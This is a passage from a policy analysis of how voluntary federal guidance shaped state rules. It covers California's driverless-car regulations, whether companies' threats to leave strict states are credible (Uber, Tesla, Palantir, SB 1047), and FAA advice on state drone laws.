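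This left the letter with few defenders. The DMV kept it in the formal proposal of March 2017, explaining that taking part in the federal process was further evidence that a company had "a robust design, development, and testing process". But the DMV narrowed the requirement so that companies testing cars with a human driver no longer had to submit the letter. It also removed the certification that R Street had criticized from the testing rules. Companies no longer needed a local ordinance before driverless tests, but they did have to notify and coordinate with local authorities. So the DMV softened the September 2016 draft before NHTSA issued new guidance.

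Another weakness of the March proposal was that it required a copy of a letter that companies had submitted to NHTSA, but NHTSA had not finished setting up the process for submitting one. NHTSA had explained in its 2016 policy that the safety assessment would take effect only after a review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the federal law on government information requests.

### The October 2017 revision

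NHTSA replaced its 2016 policy on schedule in September 2017, after President Trump took office. It described the new policy, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, as "entirely voluntary, with no compliance requirement or enforcement mechanism". NHTSA cut the 15 subjects to 12 and replaced the letter with a "voluntary safety self-assessment", which it encouraged companies to publish.

The new document was also much clearer about what states should do. JD Supra's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance for Automated Driving Systems* reports that NHTSA strongly encouraged states not to codify the guidance "as a legal requirement for any phases of development, testing, or deployment". NHTSA believed conflicting federal and state rules could slow the technology down. In its advice to state legislatures, it again asked states to let the federal Department of Transportation alone regulate safety design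 and performance.

In *NHTSA Releases Improved Federal Automated Driving System Guidance*, CEI took the request as a sign that some states' recent actions worried NHTSA. CEI had an example in California, which it had described as the first state to try to write the 2016 guidance into its rules. In later comments, CEI welcomed the removal of a contradiction that readers could have taken as a request for states to codify the guidance.

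On 10 October 2017, about a month after the new guidance appeared, the DMV deleted the letter requirement. The new text asked companies to send the department a copy of their safety assessment only if they had already published it. The department explained in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017) that the change was necessary because NHTSA had indicated it "will not require the submission" of the self-assessment and was encouraging companies to publish their approaches instead.

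The California DMV was even more direct when it finished the rules in February 2018. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department made submission voluntary "to conform to the direction given by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration". The department used the word "direction" even though no state had to follow the guidance.

Soublet gave reporters a similar account in October, stressing that the state was following NHTSA's lead, according to StateScoop's *California publishes revised autonomous vehicle regulations, highlights federal authority*. It is unusual for a state agency to name a voluntary federal document in a formal legal record as its reason for removing a duty.

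In 2016, NHTSA had also asked states not to codify its guidance, but California went ahead anyway. California responded differently in 2017 partly because NHTSA's position had become consistent. NHTSA's earlier model application for states had suggested the letter as evidence, and the agency had planned to make it mandatory, so California could present its 2016 requirement as an early version of a coming federal rule. By October 2017, NHTSA had announced that no such requirement was coming.

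The other reason is how California had written the rule. The March proposal required a copy of the letter "as specified in" the 2016 federal policy, rather than listing 15 subjects for companies to report on. NHTSA had since replaced that policy, so the DMV had to change the text. It could have made the new self-assessment compulsory or written its own list of subjects, and nothing in federal law clearly prevented it from requiring a report. It chose the weakest available option, which NHTSA had also recommended.

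The practical loss was probably small, because the letter would not have given the DMV any standard against which to fail a car. Under the final rules, a company still had to certify that its cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, give the police a plan for dealing with the vehicle and, before offering cars to the public, describe its road testing and any collisions. Some duties became more detailed in October 2017. A company planning driverless tests now had to send local authorities a list of the roads, dates, times and number of vehicles, where the March text had required it only to notify and coordinate with them. California removed one duty that it had copied from federal guidance but kept most of the ones it had written itself, so its rules as a whole still went further than the federal guidance.

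### Other explanations for the deletion

Better technology can explain why California allowed cars without a driver, but not why it dropped the safety assessment letter. The cars did not change enough between March and October 2017 to make a written safety assessment less useful, and the state arguably had more reason to want one for cars with no driver.

Industry pressure is a stronger alternative explanation for the changes to California's rules. The DMV received 86 written comments on the March proposal, including some from Ford, General Motors, Tesla, Uber and Waymo, and it acknowledged that comments had prompted most of its later amendments. For example, companies complained that they would need a new application after any "material change" to their technology, and the DMV replaced that phrase with a list of specific changes. Uber had also moved its self-driving test cars to Arizona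 in December 2016 after a dispute over California's permits.

But the timing fits the federal guidance better. Carmakers attacked the letter in October 2016, and five months later the DMV kept it in a narrower form. The DMV gave way only after NHTSA changed its position. In its written reasons, the DMV cited comments for the changes on local coordination and new applications, but only NHTSA for the letter.

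Industry may still have influenced California's rule by lobbying in Washington. CEI noted that NHTSA's 2017 guidance contained many changes that CEI and its allies had recommended. If lobbying helped produce the guidance, and the guidance then changed California's rule, both are parts of the same explanation.

The DMV's March proposal would have made companies testing driverless cars accept liability for crashes in which their cars were at fault. In October the DMV limited this requirement. It also added that, for cars in public use, a manufacturer would be liable only if the owner had maintained the car to the manufacturer's specifications. The Center for Auto Safety (2017), a consumer group, asked whether a manufacturer would escape liability if the owner had skipped an oil change. Consumer Watchdog called the revised rules a "license to kill" and argued that courts, not the DMV, should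 decide liability.

The department backed down on liability, issuing California DMV's *Second Notice of Modification* (2017) on 30 November and deleting the liability provisions by the final version. Consumer Watchdog (2017) celebrated the removal of text that it said GM had suggested. The same consumer groups had also complained that California was relying on voluntary federal policy, but the DMV kept that reliance. It seems to have regarded liability as open to argument and the federal position on the letter as settled. The comparison is imperfect because the DMV's authority to decide liability was already doubtful, which made that concession easier.

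A legal deadline might also have pushed the DMV toward a quick compromise. Senate Bill 1298 required it to adopt the rules by January 2015, so it was already late when it published its first draft. That could explain why it did not want to spend months designing a substitute for the letter, but not why it kept the letter in March 2017, when it was under the same pressure. Senate Bill 145, signed in October 2017, changed how long the DMV had to wait before approving applications, but not what companies had to submit.

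Possible federal preemption is the explanation hardest to separate from the effect of the guidance. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars. Foley & Lardner's *California Department of Motor Vehicles Gives Green Light to Autonomous Testing* (2017), a law firm's note on the October revision, warned that federal action might narrow the effect of California's rules. If California officials expected Congress to preempt their rules, they would have had little reason to fight for the letter requirement. But they did not mention the bill in their explanation, and it would have been an odd reason to delete this requirement, because the bill would have made safety assessments mandatory under federal law.

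The federal guidance probably caused California to drop the letter requirement. The state had kept it despite industry's objections, removed it within about a month of the new guidance, and cited the guidance as its reason. The result is narrow because it depended on California having borrowed the requirement from NHTSA. Consumer Watchdog had warned that a state rule anchored to "such ephemeral federal policies" could not adequately protect the public.

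### Federal and state rules since 2018

The SELF DRIVE Act never passed the Senate, so the preemption that might have worried California officials never took effect. The Department of Transportation issued further voluntary documents in October 2018 and January 2020. NHTSA never wrote the rule it had planned in 2016 to make the safety letter compulsory.

NHTSA used its binding powers for other purposes. In June 2021 it ordered carmakers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems, an approach it had listed as an option in the 2016 policy. In 2022 it amended its crash-protection standards to account for vehicles built without manual controls. It proposed a voluntary national program for automated vehicles in January 2025, and that spring it eased parts of the crash-reporting order. By the end of 2025 Congress had still not passed a general law on driverless cars, and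 in early 2026 House members were considering a new SELF DRIVE bill.

California's permit system mattered far more than the missing letter. In October 2023, after a driverless car from GM's subsidiary Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the DMV suspended the company's driverless permits. The agency found the vehicles unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. NHTSA could order recalls under a separate power, but its voluntary guidance gave it no comparable way to take a company's cars off the road.

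The 2018 rules excluded vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more, which kept driverless trucks off California's roads. The DMV published draft rules to open testing and deployment to heavy vehicles in August 2024 and formally proposed them in April 2025, the same week that a new federal framework aimed at removing barriers to automated vehicles came out. The framework cannot explain the proposal, because the state's draft was already eight months old. Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks.

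The state also moved toward stricter data rules. The 2025 proposal would have replaced the annual disengagement reports with broader and more frequent reporting, including on system failures and vehicles stuck in traffic. The DMV revised the text in December 2025. From July 2026, a separate state law signed in 2024 allows police officers to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. California was adding these reporting and enforcement duties while loosening its restrictions on trucks. At the same time, NHTSA was easing its own reporting order.

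## Whether companies leave states with strict rules

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. When a state weakens a rule soon after federal guidance appears, that threat may explain the change better than the guidance does. Uber trucked its test cars to Arizona when California demanded a permit, but California's driverless car rules still stayed stricter than the federal guidance.

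### When an exit threat is credible

Whether a company can escape a state's rule by leaving depends on what the rule covers. A road-testing rule applies only to tests inside the state, so a company can avoid it by testing elsewhere. A rule that protects a state's customers applies to any company that serves them, wherever its head office is, so a company can avoid it only by giving up those customers.

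Suppose a hypothetical company earns $50 million a year from customers in a state and spends $5 million a year complying with its rules. Moving its head office elsewhere while still selling in the state would cost $10 million and save none of the $5 million. Leaving the market would save the $5 million but lose the $50 million. If the company only tests cars in the state and can move them for $1 million, the compliance savings would exceed the cost of moving within the first year.

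Tesla moved its headquarters from California to Texas in 2021, but it still needs state permits to run driverless taxis in California. In early 2026 it held only the entry-level permit, which requires a human safety monitor in the driver's seat, according to CBT News, a trade publication for car dealers.

A company can pressure legislators by threatening to move its headquarters even if moving would not free it from the law, because they may want to keep the jobs and tax revenue. Such threats are also easy to make, and legislators rarely know what compliance would cost. They can best judge a threat by what companies have done after making similar ones.

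### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began a pilot of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a state testing permit, which cost $150 according to PYMNTS's *Uber Applying For A Self-Driving Car Testing Permit In California*. Uber argued that it did not need one because California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person," and its cars always had a person monitoring them, as Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*.

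The California DMV disagreed. After about a week of argument and a meeting that included the attorney general's office, it revoked the registrations of the 16 cars, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, invited Uber to bring the cars to his state, promising "open arms and wide open roads" and accusing California of slowing innovation. The cars left by truck on 22 December.

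Neither the permit's cost nor any difficulty in getting one can explain Uber's move to Arizona. The DMV had offered to help Uber obtain a permit "as expeditiously as possible," according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Uber may have objected to the duties that came with a permit, which included reporting crashes and disengagements, or to conceding that the rules applied to it. Sacramento's mayor also invited the company to test there, according to CalWatchdog's *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles* (2016), although a mayor could not waive a state permit.

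Uber also said it remained "100 percent committed to California," and it came back within eleven weeks. KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* reports that the DMV gave Uber an ordinary testing permit on 8 March 2017, covering two Volvos and 48 backup drivers. California had not dropped the permit requirement, and 23 other companies, including Google, Tesla and Ford, already had permits.

Uber did much of its testing in Arizona, where it had 40 self-driving cars in the Tempe area, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*. So the company moved much of its fleet, kept a small presence in California and won no change to the rule it had objected to.

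### Arizona's orders and the Tempe crash

Arizona had been courting these companies since August 2015, when Ducey signed an executive order allowing tests with or without anyone in the car. Its only requirement for the driving system was that a person, inside or outside the vehicle, could direct it if necessary. Companies did not have to apply. The order also set up an oversight committee, which met twice. IEEE Spectrum quotes a committee representative as saying that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety." No state body had collected safety data from the companies.

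A second order, signed on 1 March 2018, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement that they met federal safety standards and other conditions. The state had no process for checking these statements, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents. Uber did not have to send one because its cars carried an operator.

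On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car in Tempe struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator had spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and a television show was streaming on her phone account. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of how the woman moved.

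Eight days after the crash, Ducey ordered the state transportation department to suspend Uber's testing. In October he signed a third order creating an institute to research automated vehicles and recommend policies. The NTSB blamed mainly Uber and its operator, but it also listed the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing" as a contributing factor. California's permit requirement might not have saved the woman, since Uber already held a California permit and was also testing in San Francisco. California did, however, require companies to train their operators and report crashes.

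Uber was testing in Pittsburgh, but Pennsylvania had no testing guidance of its own before the crash. The state published guidance in July 2018, and officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced it. Companies applying to test had to describe their safety measures in either a state form or the voluntary federal safety self-assessment, and two chose the federal assessment. Pennsylvania thus began accepting the federal assessment less than a year after California stopped requiring it. Uber published its own assessment in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

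In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require these assessments and evaluate them, partly to help states. By then, 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, while 62 had a California testing permit.

### How many companies stayed in California

The number of companies with a California permit to test with a human driver rose from 23 in March 2017 to 62 in January 2019, after the state's driverless rules had taken effect. California DMV (2025) listed 30 in March 2025. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, lists 36 in June 2026 and gives the peak as 58, compared with the NTSB's 62. From either peak, the number had fallen by more than a third.

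That fall partly reflects sales and funding decisions, so it does not measure how many companies regulation drove out. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, another permit holder, in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise in 2024. Pony.ai did move its operations out of California, after the DMV had twice taken away its permit for safety reasons. The DMV later restored the permit, so the company could have continued testing.

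The amount of driving also suggests that California remained attractive. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles there in the year to November 2025. Waymo's commercial service was providing more than a million passenger trips a month by September 2025. Companies have reported 1,352 crashes in California to NHTSA since 2021, compared with 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. Crash counts are a crude measure, but they suggest that most of the cars are in the state with the most demanding permits. San Francisco offers many potential customers, and much of the industry's staff already lives nearby.

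Driverless trucks are the clearest case of companies moving their testing out of a strict state. California banned the trucks outright, so companies could not get a permit. In 2023 FleetOwner's *Newsom vetoes California's anti-autonomous truck bill* reported that Kodiak Robotics and Waymo had moved most of their testing to Texas because of California's political attitude toward the technology. In the California Governor's Office's *AB 2286 Veto Message* (2024), which rejected a bill requiring human operators, Governor Newsom wrote that 35 jurisdictions allowed tests of heavy vehicles and that California was the only state actively prohibiting them.

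The DMV lifted the ban in April 2026. A company must now drive 500,000 test miles with a human operator before it can apply to test a heavy truck without one, but only 100,000 of those miles have to be in California. A company that left for Texas can therefore meet most of the requirement with miles driven there. Competition with other states probably contributed to the change, given Newsom's argument, though better technology is also a plausible reason.

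### Warnings over SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have put safety duties on companies that train the most capable AI models. In an August letter to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI said the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, because the bill covered companies doing business in the state wherever they had their headquarters.

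Wiener was right about the headquarters, but he did not fully answer OpenAI's argument, which was also about people. An engineer who expects a startup to struggle under California's rules might found it elsewhere, and a new company with few customers in California has less to lose by avoiding the state.

Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody found out whether companies would have left California over it. Elon Musk said in July 2024 that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX to Texas, but he cited a California law about what schools tell parents about students' gender identity, and in August he came out in favor of SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco when California passed SB 53, a narrower law on frontier developers, in September 2025. This is weak evidence of how they would have responded to SB 1047, because SB 53 required less of them.

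OpenAI had made a more direct threat in May 2023, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant giving up one of the world's largest markets.

### Palantir and Colorado's AI law

Colorado passed a law on "high-risk" AI systems in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Many in the technology industry had warned that the law would make companies avoid doing business in the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft.

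Commentators connect Palantir's departure to the law more often than any other. On 17 February 2026 the data-analysis company announced in a one-sentence post that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. According to The Colorado Sun (2026), Governor Jared Polis had not been told and thought that as many as 600 people worked for the company in Colorado, directly or indirectly. Bloomberg's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reported that the new address was at first a co-working space, so it is unclear how many jobs moved.

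Complete Colorado (2026), a conservative opinion site, presented Palantir's move as a warning about the law. It relied on the company's annual report, in which Palantir wrote that the Colorado law "mirrors language and several provisions" of the EU's AI Act. But that passage is in a list of business risks that also includes the EU law and AI laws in California, Utah and Texas. Companies routinely disclose such risks to investors, and Palantir did not give the law as its reason for moving.

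The Real Deal's *Palantir moves HQ to Miami from Denver, boosting Magic City's AI industry* (2026) mentions both the coming AI rules and protests against the company in Denver. Activists objected to its work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and that same month two Colorado Democrats in Congress promised to give away the company's donations. Palantir's history makes politics a likelier explanation for the move than the AI rules. Before the company left California for Denver in 2020, its chief executive, Alex Karp, blamed the "increasing intolerance and monoculture" of Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Palantir CEO hits Silicon Valley "monoculture," may leave California* (2020). Florida also has no personal income tax, which could matter to executives.

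Palantir's move out of Colorado would not have freed it from the state's rules if its software helped make decisions about people there. The replacement law covers decisions about opportunities in Colorado made by anyone doing business in the state. There is not yet enough evidence to say that the AI law drove Palantir out.

### What studies of competition between states found

Political scientists have tested a broader version of the exit argument, mostly on pollution rules. In this "race to the bottom," each state relaxes its rules to attract business from the others, and all of them end up with weaker rules than they want. Potoski's survey of state clean air programs in *Clean Air Federalism* (2001) found that many exceeded federal standards. States tended to strengthen their programs when citizens demanded it, and economic pressure did not appear to weaken them.

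Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, tested whether states changed their enforcement of federal air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000 in response to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. They did, but according to the abstract quoted by Good Authority, a political science site, Konisky did not find the pattern a race to the bottom requires, in which a state eases enforcement when its competitors are laxer and does not respond when they are stricter. In a separate survey, *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, however, state regulators were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry.

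Other work is less reassuring. *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation* (Woods, 2006) found that states adjusted their enforcement of surface mining rules in response to enforcement by regional competitors. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, a later study by Konisky and Woods, examined 35 years of mining and air pollution enforcement and did find the one-sided pattern. It is probably the better guide to enforcement because it covers a much longer period and contradicts Konisky's own earlier results. But it measures how strictly states enforce existing rules, and provides little evidence on whether companies move.

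The opposite process is the California effect, a term from David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995). California set strict limits on car exhaust, and carmakers met them so they could sell there. Other states could then copy the limits at little extra cost to the industry, and some did. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) describes similar conditions for the EU's influence abroad. The market must be large, the rules must apply to consumers or something else that cannot easily move, and companies must find it cheaper to make one version of a product for all markets.

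Newer evidence from technology is mixed. Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites before and after the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018. Websites, including those the law did not bind, cut their connections to outside technology providers. But Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones after the same law took effect. Their finding is evidence against treating Abiri's (2025) argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, that investment flows toward regulated markets, as a general rule, although investment can fall without any existing company leaving.

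An AI developer that offers the same model nationwide might apply one state's testing rules to every user, as carmakers did with exhaust limits. A duty to notify Colorado residents about an automated decision is less likely to spread this way because companies can more easily limit the notices to Colorado.

### Exit threats with and without federal guidance

Uber's move did not depend on federal advice. Arizona had issued its order a year before NHTSA published its model state policy in September 2016, and that policy was closer to California's permit system than to Arizona's open invitation. Similarly, truck companies went to Texas because the state let them test.

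Federal standards can also make competition between states more damaging. Many states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to go beyond federal minimums, so the minimum becomes the most those agencies can require. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states drove the spread of these laws. Voluntary federal guidance gives companies a similar reference point, because they can cite any stricter state rule as a reason to invest elsewhere. But the environmental standards were binding, so the result may not apply to voluntary ones.

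Konisky and Woods also found that the race to the bottom in mining enforcement was stronger under Republican presidents. This may be because states expect less federal supervision then, but a president's party affects much more than guidance.

Federal opposition to a state law can also reduce a company's reason to leave, because waiting is cheaper than moving if the law might soon be overturned. President Trump's December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's AI law. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, then sued the state over the law, and the federal government supported the suit. A successful lawsuit would have freed xAI from the law while letting it keep its Colorado customers.

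## Drones and the Federal Aviation Administration's advice to states

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, had a stronger legal position when it advised states on drones than NHTSA had when it asked states to leave driverless car safety to the federal government. NHTSA had no standard for driverless cars that could displace a state's, whereas courts already treated air safety as a federal subject. In 1973 the Supreme Court had struck down a California city's night curfew on jets. In June 2016 the FAA added binding rules for drones under 55 pounds, which required operators to register them, keep them in sight and generally fly them below 400 feet.

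The FAA's advice therefore mostly described a power it already had, and a state that ignored the advice risked losing in court. But the limits of that power were unclear close to the ground, where drones fly and where states have long protected property and privacy. In the leading case, *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the government had taken a chicken farmer's property by repeatedly flying military planes 83 feet above his farm. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, explains in *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020) that the justices did not settle how high a landowner's rights extend.

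The FAA chose not to address state law in its 2016 rule because it decided that preemption questions about drones needed case-by-case analysis. States had to work out the limits of their authority from court decisions and the agency's advice.

### The 2015 fact sheet

The FAA published its advice to states on 17 December 2015 in its *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Fact Sheet*. About 45 states had considered drone restrictions that year. Pilots had reported 780 suspected drones by August, compared with 238 in all of 2014, and drones near wildfires had forced firefighters to ground their aircraft. The FAA warned that a "patchwork quilt" of local flight rules could limit its control of air traffic.

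The Federal Aviation Administration recommended that states and cities consult it before restricting drones' altitudes or flight paths or banning drones from an area. It said federal law would probably override any state requirement for training or for safety equipment such as geofencing, which keeps a drone out of certain places. It left states their traditional areas of regulation, including land use, privacy, trespass and policing. For example, a state could require police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance, or forbid people to hunt with drones or attach guns to them.

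The FAA was firmer about registration, saying that no state or city could add its own requirement for drones in navigable airspace without the agency's approval.

A city could read the recommendation to consult either as a warning that it had no power to act or as a courtesy before passing a law it was entitled to pass.

### Newton's drone ordinance

Newton, a city near Boston, began discussing drone rules in August 2015, mainly to protect residents' privacy. It passed an ordinance in December 2016, a year after the fact sheet, without the FAA's approval. Offenders received one warning and then a $50 fine.

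Michael Singer, a Newton resident with an FAA drone pilot certificate, sued over four of the city's drone rules, and Judge Young struck down all four in *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017).

One of Newton's rules required all drone owners to register with the city clerk. A federal appeals court had recently held that the FAA could not require hobbyists to register model aircraft, and Newton argued that cities could register them instead. Young did not decide that question, because Newton's rule covered every drone. He quoted the FAA's statement that federal registration was exclusive and noted that Newton had never obtained the FAA's approval.

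Two other rules barred people from flying drones below 400 feet over private land without the owner's consent, or at any height over city property without the city's. Since federal rules generally kept drones below 400 feet, nobody could fly one anywhere in Newton without permission. Young concluded that this amounted to a ban, which defeated Congress's 2012 instruction to integrate drones into the national airspace.

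The fourth rule banned flying a drone beyond the operator's sight. The FAA had a similar requirement, but the agency let a designated observer watch the drone instead and could waive the requirement. Young held that Newton could not impose a stricter version, because its rule interfered with federal regulation of air safety.

The FAA's advice helped each side on a different point. Singer argued that Congress had taken over the whole subject of drones. Young rejected this because the FAA, in a passage summarizing the fact sheet, had written that states might be best placed to handle some matters, such as privacy. But on registration, Young deferred to the fact sheet itself. He acknowledged that it was not a formal rule but treated it as the FAA's interpretation of its own rule. The law firm Holland & Knight called this reliance "unusual" in *Local Drone Law Struck Down by Federal Preemption*.

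The fact sheet carried more weight than the FDA's letter in the tuna case because it was backed by a binding registration rule. But it probably decided only the registration question, since Young could base the other three rulings on statutes, regulations and earlier cases. The Supreme Court narrowed this kind of deference in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), so a judge might now give such a document less weight.

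The advice alone had not deterred Newton, which gave up the four rules only after a resident sued and won. The unchallenged rules stayed in force, including a ban on using drones for surveillance, and Young noted that Newton could redraft the four.

### The campaign for a fixed altitude line

Two years before the Newton decision, California's governor vetoed a similar rule, Senate Bill 142, which would have made anyone who flew a drone below 350 feet over private property without consent liable for trespass. Its sponsor, state senator Hannah-Beth Jackson, wanted to stop people from using camera drones to look into windows, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015). But the bill applied whether or not a flight invaded anyone's privacy.

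Amazon and Google opposed the bill. Amazon wanted its delivery drones to take the most direct route. Capital Public Radio (2015) reported that the bill was a couple of votes short in the state Senate for a while, but it eventually passed by 21 votes to 12, according to Courthouse News. An association of news photographers also asked for a veto, arguing that nobody could comply with the law or enforce it.

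Governor Jerry Brown vetoed the bill on 9 September 2015. In his veto message, which did not mention preemption, Brown (2015) wrote that the bill could expose hobbyists and "the FAA-approved commercial user alike" to burdensome litigation, and that the issue needed a closer look.

The fact sheet cannot explain Brown's veto, because the FAA published it three months later. The agency had proposed its drone rules that February, so Brown may have expected more federal regulation, but nothing in his veto message suggests that this influenced him. His concern about lawsuits and the industry's opposition are better explanations.

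The idea returned in late 2017, when the Uniform Law Commission began drafting a model law on drones and trespass. States appoint the commission's lawyers, judges, professors and legislators to write laws that any state may adopt. The early drafts drew a line 100 or 200 feet above the land and any buildings on it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Drone Revolution Shakes Up Tort Law*, flying below the line without permission would be trespass even if it did no harm, with exceptions for emergencies and court orders.

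Supporters argued that a fixed line would give both landowners and drone companies certainty and would restore an owner's ordinary right to keep others off the land, which does not depend on proof of damage. Drone companies replied that *Causby* protected a landowner's use of the land and gave no general right to exclude aircraft. They also thought federal law would displace any state altitude line. One industry representative doubted that anyone on the ground could tell 100 feet from 200, and another reportedly answered "zero" when asked what height the industry would accept.

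The drafting committee had suggested that the FAA agreed with the 200-foot line. In July 2018, the chief lawyers of the FAA and the Department of Transportation wrote back that no official position, including the 2015 fact sheet, supported the line, and that it would be "in tension with decades of established precedent" in the federal courts. GAO notes that the FAA took no official position on any of the drafts, so the letter had no legal force.

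The committee tried other versions of the line and then dropped it. From early 2019, its drafts instead required a landowner to show that a flight had substantially interfered with the use of the land, which a court would judge by 12 factors. This rule was less strict for drone operators, and an industry group welcomed it as a "thoughtful, reasoned set of compromises".

Property lawyers then criticized the new draft. Henry Smith, the Harvard professor leading a new restatement of property law, pointed out that under the draft, a drone one inch above the grass would not be trespassing unless it caused substantial interference. The commission withdrew the draft in July 2019 and suspended the project in January 2020.

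In *Clearing the Air*, Turner and Baxenberg (2020) blame a last-minute campaign by property-rights advocates, though they acknowledge that the committee had changed its draft substantially within a year. Both work at Wiley, a law firm with a drone practice. In both their account and GAO's, industry and federal criticism came before the committee abandoned the line, but neither account separates the effects of each. The federal letter probably helped the industry, because the committee could no longer claim the FAA's support. But property lawyers, not the FAA, stopped the weaker version from reaching the states.

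### What changed in 2023

On 14 July 2023, the FAA replaced the fact sheet with *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. The agency explained that some people had taken the 2015 recommendation to consult it as a sign that states could regulate drone safety with its help. The FAA rejected that reading and ruled out any "co-regulation" of safety or airspace.

| Subject | 2015 advice | 2023 advice |
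|---|---|---|
| Altitude limits, flight paths and bans | Consult the FAA first | Preempted if the aim is safety or efficient use of airspace; otherwise it depends on the effect on safety and on how much flying the law prevents |
| Safety equipment and training | Probably preempted | Preempted |
| State or local registration | Only with FAA approval | Likely allowed if purely administrative |
| Takeoff and landing sites | No specific advice | Left to states and cities |
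| Privacy, trespass and policing | Generally left to states and cities | Still left to them, with many more examples |

The agency also told states not to adopt and enforce its safety rules as state law. It said they could not license drone pilots, create drone "highways" or lease the air above roads to drone operators. For delivery companies that the Department of Transportation has authorized as air carriers, the FAA pointed to a 1978 statute that bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. A state law might therefore apply to a hobbyist but not to one of these companies.

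The revision was more favorable to state laws with other aims, such as privacy. The FAA said federal law would very likely displace a citywide drone ban meant to protect privacy, but that a low-altitude restriction over parks or schools would be more likely to survive. It cited the Newton decision as an example of a citywide ban. It also accepted that a state could penalize flights just above someone's land if they substantially interfered with the owner's use of it. This test resembles the one industry had supported at the Uniform Law Commission.

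Readers disagreed about how the guidance affected state and local authority. In *New FAA Fact Sheet Clears the Air on Local Drone Regulation*, Wiley saw an intent to "clip the wings" of state and local regulators. A commentator in the State Aviation Journal was "pleasantly surprised" that the FAA recognized some state and local authority near the ground. Both readings are fair, because the FAA had claimed authority over safety more firmly while describing in more detail what states could do on other matters.

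### How Texas used the new advice

Texas passed its drone law in 2013, before the FAA issued either fact sheet. The law makes it a crime to photograph a person or private property from a drone with intent to conduct surveillance, with at least 21 exemptions. Texas also bans flights below 400 feet over prisons, large sports venues and critical infrastructure such as refineries.

Two press associations and a journalist challenged the law. A federal trial judge rejected their preemption claim in 2020 but blocked the law on other constitutional grounds in 2022. The Fifth Circuit reversed the 2022 ruling in *National Press v. McCraw* in October 2023. In January 2024 the same judges replaced their opinion with a revised one, which also left the law in place.

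In *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (2024), Judge Willett upheld Texas's limits on drone surveillance against a free speech challenge. He reasoned that the state had a substantial interest in privacy and that small, silent drones could take pictures an ordinary snoop could not. The FAA's advice was not the reason for this ruling, because the preemption claim concerned only the flight bans.

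On the flight bans, Willett relied mainly on the FAA's decision to leave preemption out of its 2016 rule. He found further support for Texas in the new fact sheet, which the parties had told the court about shortly before oral argument. The FAA had written in it that restrictions over certain critical infrastructure were more likely to be permissible if they applied only at lower altitudes.

That reading is questionable. In the FAA's example, drones could still cross the site higher up. Federal rules generally keep drones below 400 feet, so a ban up to that height leaves most of them no lawful way to cross, as Newton's permission rules did. Texas had a better case than Newton because it restricted particular sites instead of a whole city and exempted commercial operators who followed FAA rules. But Willett also wrote that the FAA "has never pursued such goals" as national uniformity, although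 in 2015 the agency had called airspace free from inconsistent state and local restrictions "essential".

Wiley's *Fifth Circuit Shoots Down First Amendment and Preemption Arguments* called the court's use of the fact sheet a misreading and warned that the decision might encourage similar laws elsewhere. Whether or not Willett read it correctly, Texas benefited from a document that the FAA had revised partly to discourage state regulation. The law firm Haynes Boone (2024) noted that journalists must again comply with the whole law. Part of that law had also become stricter, because the exemption for commercial flights over prisons appears to have dropped out when the legislature moved the prison rules into the penal code in September 2023.

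### The voluntary privacy practices of 2016

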